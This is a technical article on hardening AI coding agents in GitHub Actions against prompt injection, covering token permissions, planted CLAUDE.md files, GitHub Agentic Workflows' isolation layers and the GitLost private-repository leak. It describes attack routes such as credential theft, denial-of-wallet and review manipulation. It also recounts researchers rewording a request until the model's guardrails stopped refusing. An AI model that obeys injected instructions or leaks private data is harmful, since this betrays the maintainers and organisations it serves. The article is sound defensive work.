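A short `permissions` block limits the damage if an attacker gets the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. It has no effect on the token that Claude Code Action uses by default, which comes from Anthropic's GitHub App. A maintainer can pass the `GITHUB_TOKEN` to the action instead, or create a custom app with access only to code, issues and pull requests. If an agent commits code with the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the project's tests won't run on its changes, because GitHub doesn't start workflows for commits made with that token.

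*Security* requires the `GITHUB_TOKEN` for workflows that strangers can trigger and warns against using a personal access token. A personal access token stays the same from run to run, so an attacker could recover it piece by piece across many issues. The `GITHUB_TOKEN` expires when the job ends, so pieces recovered from earlier runs are useless.

Each permission also has to be on the job that needs it. OpenAI's example workflow sensibly runs Codex in one job and posts its review in another, but it gives the Codex job permission to write to pull requests, which that job never does. The job that posts the review has no `permissions` block, so it gets the repository's default. A maintainer who copies the example should move the write permission to the second job.

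### Fewer tools

Removing the shell from a reviewing agent stopped every credential theft among the nine attacks, including that of the Gemini key, but broke one ordinary task that needed a shell. Isbarov and colleagues caution that an attacker could still make the agent misuse its remaining tools, for example to write a file that something else later runs.

Microsoft found an attack of this kind in a copy of a documentation project. The project's triage agent could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. Somebody posted an issue that looked like a feature request and led the agent to open a pull request adding hidden code to a documentation page. If a maintainer had merged it, the page could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft's researchers think the attacker was testing the method before using it elsewhere. The agent needed all three tools to fix documentation,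 so the project could not have removed any of them without giving up that service.

A maintainer can also limit how often an agent uses a tool. Claude Code Action has a setting that caps calls to a given script, and Anthropic's example allows two calls to a script that edits labels. With that cap, an attack like hackerbot-claw's attempt to label every open issue at Datadog would stop after two calls.

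Denial-of-wallet attacks still worked because the project pays for the text the model reads and writes even when the agent has no tools. Isbarov and colleagues suggest rejecting very long descriptions before they reach the model, though this would also reject some legitimate pull requests. Anthropic provides a limit on the number of turns, which should help because the project pays for the attacker's description again on each turn.

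### Instruction files

Deleting Markdown files from the checkout stopped all six attacks that used a planted instruction file. But it also removes the owners' instructions and any documentation the agent might need to check. A filter on file names is hard to maintain because the list of instruction files keeps growing. Skipping pull requests that change only instruction files doesn't work, since an attacker can include a code change.

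*Security* recommends a workflow that checks out the base branch in the main folder, puts the contributor's version in a subfolder, and tells Claude it may read files there. This keeps the owners' instructions, which makes it better than deleting every Markdown file. A maintainer should still remove the instruction files from the subfolder, because Claude Code can load a CLAUDE.md from a subfolder when it opens a file there.

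Version 7 of `actions/checkout` refuses to fetch a fork's code under `pull_request_target`, which also keeps planted files from reaching the runner by that route. Maintainers can turn off this protection with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` option. GitHub planned to extend the protection to older versions on 16 July but postponed the change the day before. A workflow pinned to an exact older version won't get the change until someone updates the pin. `actions/checkout` still fetches the contributor's files under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger.

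### Why a reviewer that can't merge can still do harm

An agent with advisory-only permissions can comment on a pull request but can't merge it. All nine attacks still worked under this restriction, partly because none of them tried to merge anything. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it exposed a credential, ran up the bill or kept the review from mentioning a flaw, so they could not measure the restriction's main benefit, which is blocking merges.

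The result still matters for judgment manipulation. A reviewing agent affects a project mainly by influencing what its maintainers believe. Removing the agent's permission to merge doesn't change its review, and a maintainer who sees a clean review may merge the flawed code by hand.

Advisory-only permissions are useful if maintainers treat the agent's comments as reasons to look more closely at a change and never as a reason to skip their own review. An attacker who silences the agent then only deprives them of a helpful comment. But the agent saves less time, because a person still has to read every change it found harmless.

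### Telling the model to ignore injected instructions

Microsoft recommends that operators use the system prompt (their standing instructions to the model) to state that everything in issues, comments and files is data from an untrusted author. It also recommends that they name the agent's one task there and instruct the agent to refuse anything else. Microsoft presents this as an additional layer that makes the agent more predictable and blocks simple attacks.

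A warning to the model isn't a guard, because the model under attack has to apply it. An attacker who knows the warning can word a request so that it seems to be part of the permitted task. Microsoft's attack on Claude Code Action disguised the injected request as a compliance review. Wording can't get an attacker past a list of allowed users, because the check compares account names and doesn't interpret the issue.

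The warning helps even less against a planted CLAUDE.md. Claude Code Action has instructions for the model to follow that file, while Microsoft's suggested wording would have the model distrust the contents of every file. A model that obeys the warning ignores the owners' rules, but if it makes an exception for CLAUDE.md, it also follows the attacker's version.

Filters that run before the model are more dependable against the tricks they cover. Claude Code Action removes HTML comments, invisible characters and several other kinds of hidden text. It can also pass on only comments from a list of people, which helps when a maintainer starts Claude in a discussion that strangers have joined. *Security* warns that attackers may find new ways to hide text, and neither filter removes visible instructions from an issue's body.

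### Passing only the issue's number

Wang and colleagues suggest that a public workflow give the agent only the issue number and have the agent fetch the text itself. The stranger's text then arrives as a tool result, separate from the maintainer's prompt, and a model may give it less authority.

But the agent still reads the text, and Aikido stole tokens from Claude even when Claude had fetched the text itself. *GitInject* didn't compare the two methods, so there is little evidence that fetching the text makes a model harder to manipulate.

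Having the agent fetch the text itself can also weaken other defences. The agent then needs a tool that can reach GitHub, and usually a token, whereas an agent that receives the text in its prompt can work without either. The text may have changed since the event that started the run, and a scanner such as TaintAWI is likely to miss the path from the text to the agent.

If an agent only classifies issues, it is better to pass it the issue text directly and remove its access to GitHub. If the agent needs a long discussion, an ordinary workflow step can first fetch the discussion, remove hidden text and shorten it. Passing only the issue number makes more sense for an agent that already needs to search GitHub.

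### Fixed formats for the answer

A fixed format limits what a manipulated answer can do in a later script. Codex's `--output-schema` setting lets the maintainer define the JSON structure of its answer. The structure should also limit the values. If it requires only a list of strings, an attacker can still choose any label, including one that another workflow treats as approval.

Free text is harder to restrict, since a false summary can still fit the required format. Even a review that allows only "approve" or "reject" can be wrong, so a fixed list of answers works best for small decisions where the maintainers could tolerate the agent choosing any of them by mistake. The list also makes the agent less flexible, since it can't propose a new label.

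### Hardening an open triage workflow

The workflow below is a simplified example modelled on OpenAI's issue labeler. Suppose that the repository's default gives the `GITHUB_TOKEN` write access.

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

jobs:
  choose-label:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.codex.outputs.final-message }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
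      - id: codex
        uses: openai/codex-action@v1
        with:
          openai-api-key: ${{ secrets.OPENAI_API_KEY }}
          allow-users: "*"
          sandbox: workspace-write
          prompt: |
            Choose a label for this issue.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}

  apply-label:
    needs: choose-label
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
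    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          LABEL: ${{ needs.choose-label.outputs.label }}
        run: gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL"
```

Any GitHub account can start Codex, which runs in a job where `actions/checkout` has saved a token that can change the project's code. The second job will apply whatever label Codex returns. The maintainers could make six changes and still keep the service open to everyone:

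1. **Set `permissions` for each job.** Codex's job gets read access to the code, and the labelling job gets write access to issues. An attacker who takes the token from Codex's job can no longer change anything with it, but could still try to steal the OpenAI key.
2. **Add `persist-credentials: false`.** This keeps the read-only token off the disk. The change makes little difference in a public repository, though it would matter if somebody later gave the job more permissions. The OpenAI key is still at risk.
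3. **Change the sandbox to `read-only`.** Codex can no longer change files or send data over the network with its own commands. The file also states `drop-sudo`, the default that removes administrator rights and protects secrets in memory. OpenAI warns that a read-only mode isn't enough by itself to protect secrets. Codex could still repeat something it has read in its answer or in the public log.
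4. **Use a separate API key with a low spending limit.** A thief can spend only up to the limit, and the maintainers can revoke the key without breaking other workflows. Until they notice, the thief can use it.
5. **Add a five-minute timeout.** This ends runs that an attacker tries to prolong. The attacker can still open many issues, and might use up the month's budget for triage.
6. **Check the answer against three labels.** The script rejects everything else, including a list of several labels. An attacker can still get Codex to choose the wrong label from the three.

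The result looks like this:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

permissions: {}

jobs:
  choose-label:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 5
    permissions:
      contents: read
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.codex.outputs.final-message }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - id: codex
        uses: openai/codex-action@v1
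        with:
          openai-api-key: ${{ secrets.TRIAGE_OPENAI_KEY }}
          allow-users: "*"
          safety-strategy: drop-sudo
          sandbox: read-only
          prompt: |
            Answer with one word: bug, documentation or question.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}

  apply-label:
    needs: choose-label
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
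    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          LABEL: ${{ needs.choose-label.outputs.label }}
        run: |
          case "$LABEL" in
            bug|documentation|question)
              gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
            *) exit 1 ;;
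          esac
```

The stranger's text is still in the prompt. Passing only the issue's number instead would require giving Codex network access, which the third change removed.

The maintainers could also delete the `allow-users` line, so that only people with write access can start Codex. That would protect the key from strangers, but the workflow would no longer sort strangers' issues. They could have the workflow start when a maintainer adds a particular label, but a maintainer who has read the issue closely enough to do that might as well choose the right label. For this small task, letting anyone start the agent is reasonable if its key is limited. An agent that investigates bugs or writes fixes needs more access and can save a maintainer hours of work, so it is well worth having a maintainer start it.

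## Separating the agent from secrets and write access

An agent that investigates bugs needs a shell and read access to the whole project, so a maintainer can't make it safe just by removing tools. The maintainer can instead keep credentials where the agent can't reach them and have other jobs make the changes it requests. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on GitHub Actions from tasks written in plain language, takes this approach. It entered public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it became generally available on 28 October.

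### Expecting the agent to be deceived

GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) sets out the threat model. In an ordinary Actions job, every program can reach the job's credentials and connect to any website. That is convenient when the maintainers wrote every step, but an agent that has read a stranger's issue may be following the stranger's instructions. GitHub therefore assumes that the agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't" and will misuse its legitimate channels.

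The defences must then work even when an injection succeeds. GitHub arranges them in three layers. The bottom layer is the runner's virtual machine and the containers on it, which are isolated environments with their own view of the files and the network. The middle layer is the configuration that determines what each container can connect to and which credentials it receives. The top layer divides the run into stages and controls what passes from one stage to the next. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the isolation should hold even if an attacker runs arbitrary code in the agent's container, unless the attacker finds a flaw in a trusted component such as the firewall, the container software or the operating system.

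GitHub excludes covert channels, which carry information by means not intended for communication. Meged's leak through Hugging Face's download counts was close to a covert channel. A firewall that allows access to a website with public counters would presumably not stop such a leak.

### From a Markdown file to a workflow

A maintainer writes a Markdown file with settings at the top and the task below. This simplified example answers questions on a public project:

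```markdown
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
engine: copilot
network:
  allowed: [defaults]
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: ["example/app"]
    min-integrity: none
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
---

Read the new issue. If the documentation answers it,
post a comment that points to the right page.
```

The last setting declares a safe output, a limited write operation that the agent can request but a separate job carries out. Here the agent can request one comment.

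A compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow with a name ending in `.lock.yml`. It rejects invalid settings and secrets inserted through expressions, and it pins each action to an exact version. In strict mode, the default, it also prohibits giving the agent write permissions or using wildcards in the list of permitted websites. Maintainers can also have it run zizmor and two other workflow scanners.

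Changes to the settings take effect only when someone recompiles the file, whereas edits to the task apply from the next run. GitHub also tells maintainers to update the product's own pinned actions with its compile or update command rather than by merging automated pull requests. A project that never runs either command keeps the old version.

### One issue from start to finish

Suppose a stranger opens an issue titled *Crash on startup* that contains a hidden instruction to publish the agent's API key. By default, nothing would happen, because only users with write access can start a workflow, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. These maintainers want to answer strangers, so they have also set `roles: all`. The issue then goes through these stages:

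1. The pre-activation job checks the role of the account that started the run and other conditions, such as whether the workflow has passed its end date. The stranger passes because the maintainers admit everyone.
2. The activation job cleans the issue's text. It disables mentions of other users, removes control characters, replaces links to unapproved websites and cuts off very long text. It also turns HTML tags into text in parentheses.
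3. The agent job, which has read-only permissions, checks out the repository and starts the agent in its own container.
4. The agent reads the issue and follows the hidden instruction, but it finds no API key. Its requests to the model go through a proxy in another container, which holds the key. Its requests to GitHub go through a gateway, which holds the GitHub token and can filter what comes back. A firewall blocks connections to any website that isn't on the list.
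5. The agent requests a comment. The safe-outputs server saves the request in a file instead of sending it to GitHub. After the agent stops, another step searches the saved files for known secrets and masks them.
6. A detection job gives the saved request, any code changes and the original prompt to a second agent, which has no write permissions. It looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops.
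7. A safe-output job, which has permission to write to issues, checks the request against the limits and posts the comment. A final job summarises the run.

The theft fails at the fourth stage even though the model complied. The methods that Guan and Microsoft used to take Anthropic's API key would fail here too, because the key isn't in the agent's container.

### Gaps in the separation

The proxy keeps the model provider's key out of the agent's container, but it doesn't check which program in the container is making a request. GitHub warns against treating the proxy as a barrier to code already running there. An attacker who controls such code could presumably use the model at the project's expense without seeing the key. Rojas reports a default cap of $10 per run, which limits the loss from each issue but not the number of issues an attacker can open.

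Coding agents need the compilers and other programs installed on the runner, so GitHub makes much of the runner's file system visible inside the agent's container, mostly as read-only, and hides selected paths. According to GitHub's description of this mode, the visible files include the runner's home directory, which the agent can also write to. If an earlier step saves a login there, the maintainer should check that the agent can't read it.

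The activation job's text cleaning gives limited protection against injection. It replaces the angle brackets around an HTML comment with parentheses instead of deleting the comment, so the model can still read the words. In Nakibly and Babo's tests, deleting HTML comments stopped every injected action, so GitHub appears to be giving up a simple protection.

Threat detection also depends on a model. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, with a security prompt, and some of the text it reads comes from that agent, which an attacker may have manipulated. It is still a useful additional check because an attacker has to get past two agents with different instructions. Maintainers can also scan for credentials and vulnerable code with conventional tools, which aren't susceptible to prompt injection.

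In GitHub's documented job order, the agent job saves its cache before the detection job starts, so a threat verdict blocks the comment but does not by itself remove what the agent stored for later runs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* addresses part of this problem by keeping the agent's memory in separate branches based on how trustworthy the run's input was. An agent that reads strangers' issues then can't write to the memory of one that reads only maintainers' text. For ordinary caches, GitHub advises workflow authors not to share writable keys between trusted and untrusted runs, the mistake that made Clinejection possible.

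### GitLost

The theft in the example failed because the agent had no key. Levi, in *GitLost*, described an attack in July 2026 that needed no key. Levi works for Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, and the attack targeted a workflow with four relevant features:

- It started when somebody assigned an issue.
- It gave the agent the issue's title and body.
- It let the agent post a comment.
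- It gave the agent read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a comment on the public issue.

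According to Levi, GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by trying variations until adding one ordinary word made the model rephrase its output instead of refusing. This suggests the guardrails relied on the model's training to refuse rather than on a permission check, which would have given the same result regardless of the wording.

The attack proves that the path existed, but because the repositories in Levi's evidence belonged to Noma, it provides little information about how often it would succeed or whether anybody has used it against a real organisation.

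SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents GitLost as a flaw in the product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to how the workflow was configured. The second description has some basis. GitHub says an agent needs a personal access token to read other repositories, so somebody had to create one and put it in the workflow.

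But reading several repositories is a supported use of the product. GitHub's preview announcement quoted a customer at the used-car retailer Carvana who valued agents for changes that span multiple repositories. The organisation's mistake was to give an agent that answered the public access to several repositories. GitHub's design made the mistake damaging because it controlled what the agent could do without tracking where the text in its answer came from.

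### How private text passes through a permitted comment

The table compares GitHub's documented layers with the comment in GitLost. It covers the whole design because Levi's list of settings doesn't show that every layer was active in the test.

| Layer | What it controls | Why the private text could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Role check | Who starts the run | An automation started it by assigning the issue |
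| Read-only agent | Direct changes to GitHub | The agent only had to read the file |
| Credentials outside the container | Access to keys and tokens | The gateway can use the token to fetch the file for the agent |
| Firewall | Websites the agent contacts | A separate job posts the comment on GitHub |
| Safe outputs | Type, number and format of changes | The workflow permitted a comment |
| Secret redaction | Known credentials | A private README isn't a credential |
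| Threat detection | A model's judgement of the output | The model may not recognise the text as private |

Safe outputs would have prevented the agent from deleting a branch or posting fifty comments, but a single comment can still do harm because its text can contain anything the agent has read. Lowering the limit from three comments to one would not have helped, since one comment is enough to leak a README.

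GitHub's product page presents six layers that "prevent agents from leaking private data" and applies them to the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. But in the page's diagram, private data means secrets and credentials. For a company with private repositories, source code, customer names and unreleased plans are also private data, and an agent often has to read them to do its job.

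### Would a narrower scope or an integrity filter have helped?

A narrower read scope would have stopped GitLost. Without the extra token, the agent could not have opened the private repository. The maintainers could also have used the `allowed-repos` setting to limit the agent to the public repository. According to GitHub, this setting defaults to every repository the token can read.

This protection doesn't depend on the model, but the agent could no longer check a private repository before answering a customer's question. An organisation that needs an agent both to read private repositories and to answer the public could use two workflows, one that reads private repositories and reports only to private ones, and another that answers the public from public material.

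An integrity filter is less certain to have helped. It assigns content a level based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it, and the gateway removes anything below a chosen level before the agent sees it.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
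| `unapproved` | Content from people who have contributed code or are proposing their first change to the project |
| `none` | Everything else, including issues from people with no connection to the project |

Public repositories default to the `approved` level. A stranger's issue falls below that level, so the gateway should remove it if the agent tries to fetch it. But GitHub says the filter applies to the agent's requests to GitHub and to GitHub commands in earlier steps. If a workflow puts the issue's text directly into the prompt, the text may not be filtered.

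Maintainers can also let an issue through by adding a label they have designated as a sign of approval. An automatic labeler should not be able to add that label. The GitLost issue looked like a normal business request, so somebody might well have approved it.

Many public agents can't use the default because they exist to answer strangers. GitHub says to set the level to `none` for triage workflows that need everyone's issues, but this setting also admits attackers. The `unapproved` level would exclude many users who report bugs but have never contributed code.

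The filter would also have let the private README through, because everything in a private repository counts as `approved`. It checks whether the agent should trust a text, not whether the public may read it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, acknowledges that the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories. The filter also can't detect that a maintainer's account has been stolen, so comments from that account would still count as `approved`.

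### Tracking where the text came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. GitHub Next bases its integrity filter on a version of this method in which every item and every agent has two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label records which private sources are involved, and the integrity label how far the data can be trusted.

Let *S*(*x*) be the secrecy tags of *x* and *I*(*x*) its integrity tags. For an agent *a* and a resource *r*, the rules are:

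- *a* may read *r* only if *S*(*r*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*a*) ⊆ *I*(*r*).
- *a* may write to *r* only if *S*(*a*) ⊆ *S*(*r*) and *I*(*r*) ⊆ *I*(*a*).

In GitLost, the agent could read the private repository `testlocal`, so *S*(*a*) would contain a tag for it. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so *S*(*r*) is empty. Since {`testlocal`} is not a subset of the empty set, the rule forbids the comment however the issue is worded.

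When GitHub Next described the filter, GitHub's product tracked secrecy labels but did not block writes because of them. In March, GitHub had promised controls based on an author's role and on whether a repository was public or private. The integrity filter provides the role-based control. Enforcing secrecy labels would add the one based on repository visibility, which was needed in the GitLost case.

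The gateway's code contains some of the necessary parts. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev describes a guard on write operations and a wildcard that lets an agent write regardless of its secrecy tags. In a copy of the gateway's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, the guard's settings depend on the agent's read scope. The guard accepts everything if the agent can read all repositories, and accepts a named repository's private data if the agent's scope is that repository. This lets the agent send the safe-outputs server anything it was allowed to read, whether or not the resulting comment will be public. A workflow could therefore still leak private data even if its author narrowed the scope to one public and one private repository.

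*Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes a similar method that Microsoft has developed outside CI. Labels accumulate as the agent works, so a result based on two documents is available only to people who could read both, and a result influenced by an untrusted source remains untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy engine can allow the action, block it or ask a person.

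One of Microsoft's code examples closely matches GitLost. In it, reading a repository file marks the agent's context as private, and the tool for commenting on public issues then can't run. A file-writing tool can't run whenever the context includes untrusted text. The example shows how a developer would express the policy, but no published study appears to have tested this method against attacks on live CI workflows, though *GitInject* tested simpler defences this way.

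Such a test would need to measure lost work as well as blocked attacks. An agent that has read one private file can't post even "fixed in the next release" on a public issue, because the system can't determine how much of the file that sentence reveals. The rule against untrusted text would also stop an agent from writing a fix for a bug that a stranger reported. Somebody would have to approve these exceptions, and a busy maintainer might soon do so without reading closely. The decision would at least be narrower than an ordinary approval, since the maintainer would know that the text might contain private data.

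### What the general release changed

GitHub made the product available for every repository on github.com, on free and paid plans. Rojas reports two new forms of isolation. Agents can run in micro-VMs, small virtual machines that separate them from the runner more strongly than containers do. Workflows that span several repositories can use "enclaves" designed to prevent leaks.

Micro-VMs wouldn't have prevented GitLost, because the agent never left its container. Enclaves address the right problem, but Rojas repeats other coverage of them without explaining how they work, so it is unclear whether they enforce the secrecy rules or would have blocked that comment.

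Workflow authors can also easily create exceptions to these protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. GitHub confirms that authors can use either one, and that the list of safe outputs constrains neither. Authors can also turn off the firewall or pass a credential to one of the agent's tools.

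A maintainer might add a custom job that reads a version number from the agent's answer and publishes a package with that number. The job holds a publishing token and acts on text that a stranger may have influenced, which is Prompt-to-Script again. The agent is still read-only and has no secrets, but the script has to validate the answer as it would in any other workflow. The compiled file lists every job's permissions and secrets, so it is a better guide to what a workflow can do than the product's list of protections.

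Maintainers can require a person to approve sensitive changes after threat detection and before the job that writes to GitHub runs. GitHub enforces the pause outside the agent's control. In a case like GitLost, the reviewer would see the proposed comment and might recognise the private text. The requirement suits an agent that opens a few pull requests a week, but few projects would want to approve every answer to a user's question.

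### When the review itself is wrong

Isolation doesn't correct a manipulated review. In *GitInject*, a planted CLAUDE.md file led Claude to describe a weak security check as properly handled. If an agent in GitHub's system wrote the same review, the safe-output job would post it, because it would be a single permitted comment containing no secrets or private text.

The threat-detection agent would probably not notice the omission. It checks the first agent's output for leaks, malicious changes and forbidden actions, using the saved output and prompt without access to the current repository. To find a flaw that the review left out, it would have to examine the contributor's code.

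The integrity filter can keep untrusted code away from an agent, but a code-review agent has to read the code it reviews. GitHub Next recommends the `merged` level for these agents, so that they see only content that has already passed review. That setting makes sense for an agent that refactors existing code, but it prevents a code-review agent from assessing an outsider's pull request before a maintainer merges it, which is when most projects want the review.

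Information-flow labels have the same limit. They can record that an outsider's text influenced a review, but this is true of every review of an outside contribution, accurate or not. Requiring approval before the agent posts its comment doesn't solve the problem either, because the maintainer would see only a favourable review and have to read the code to find what was missing.
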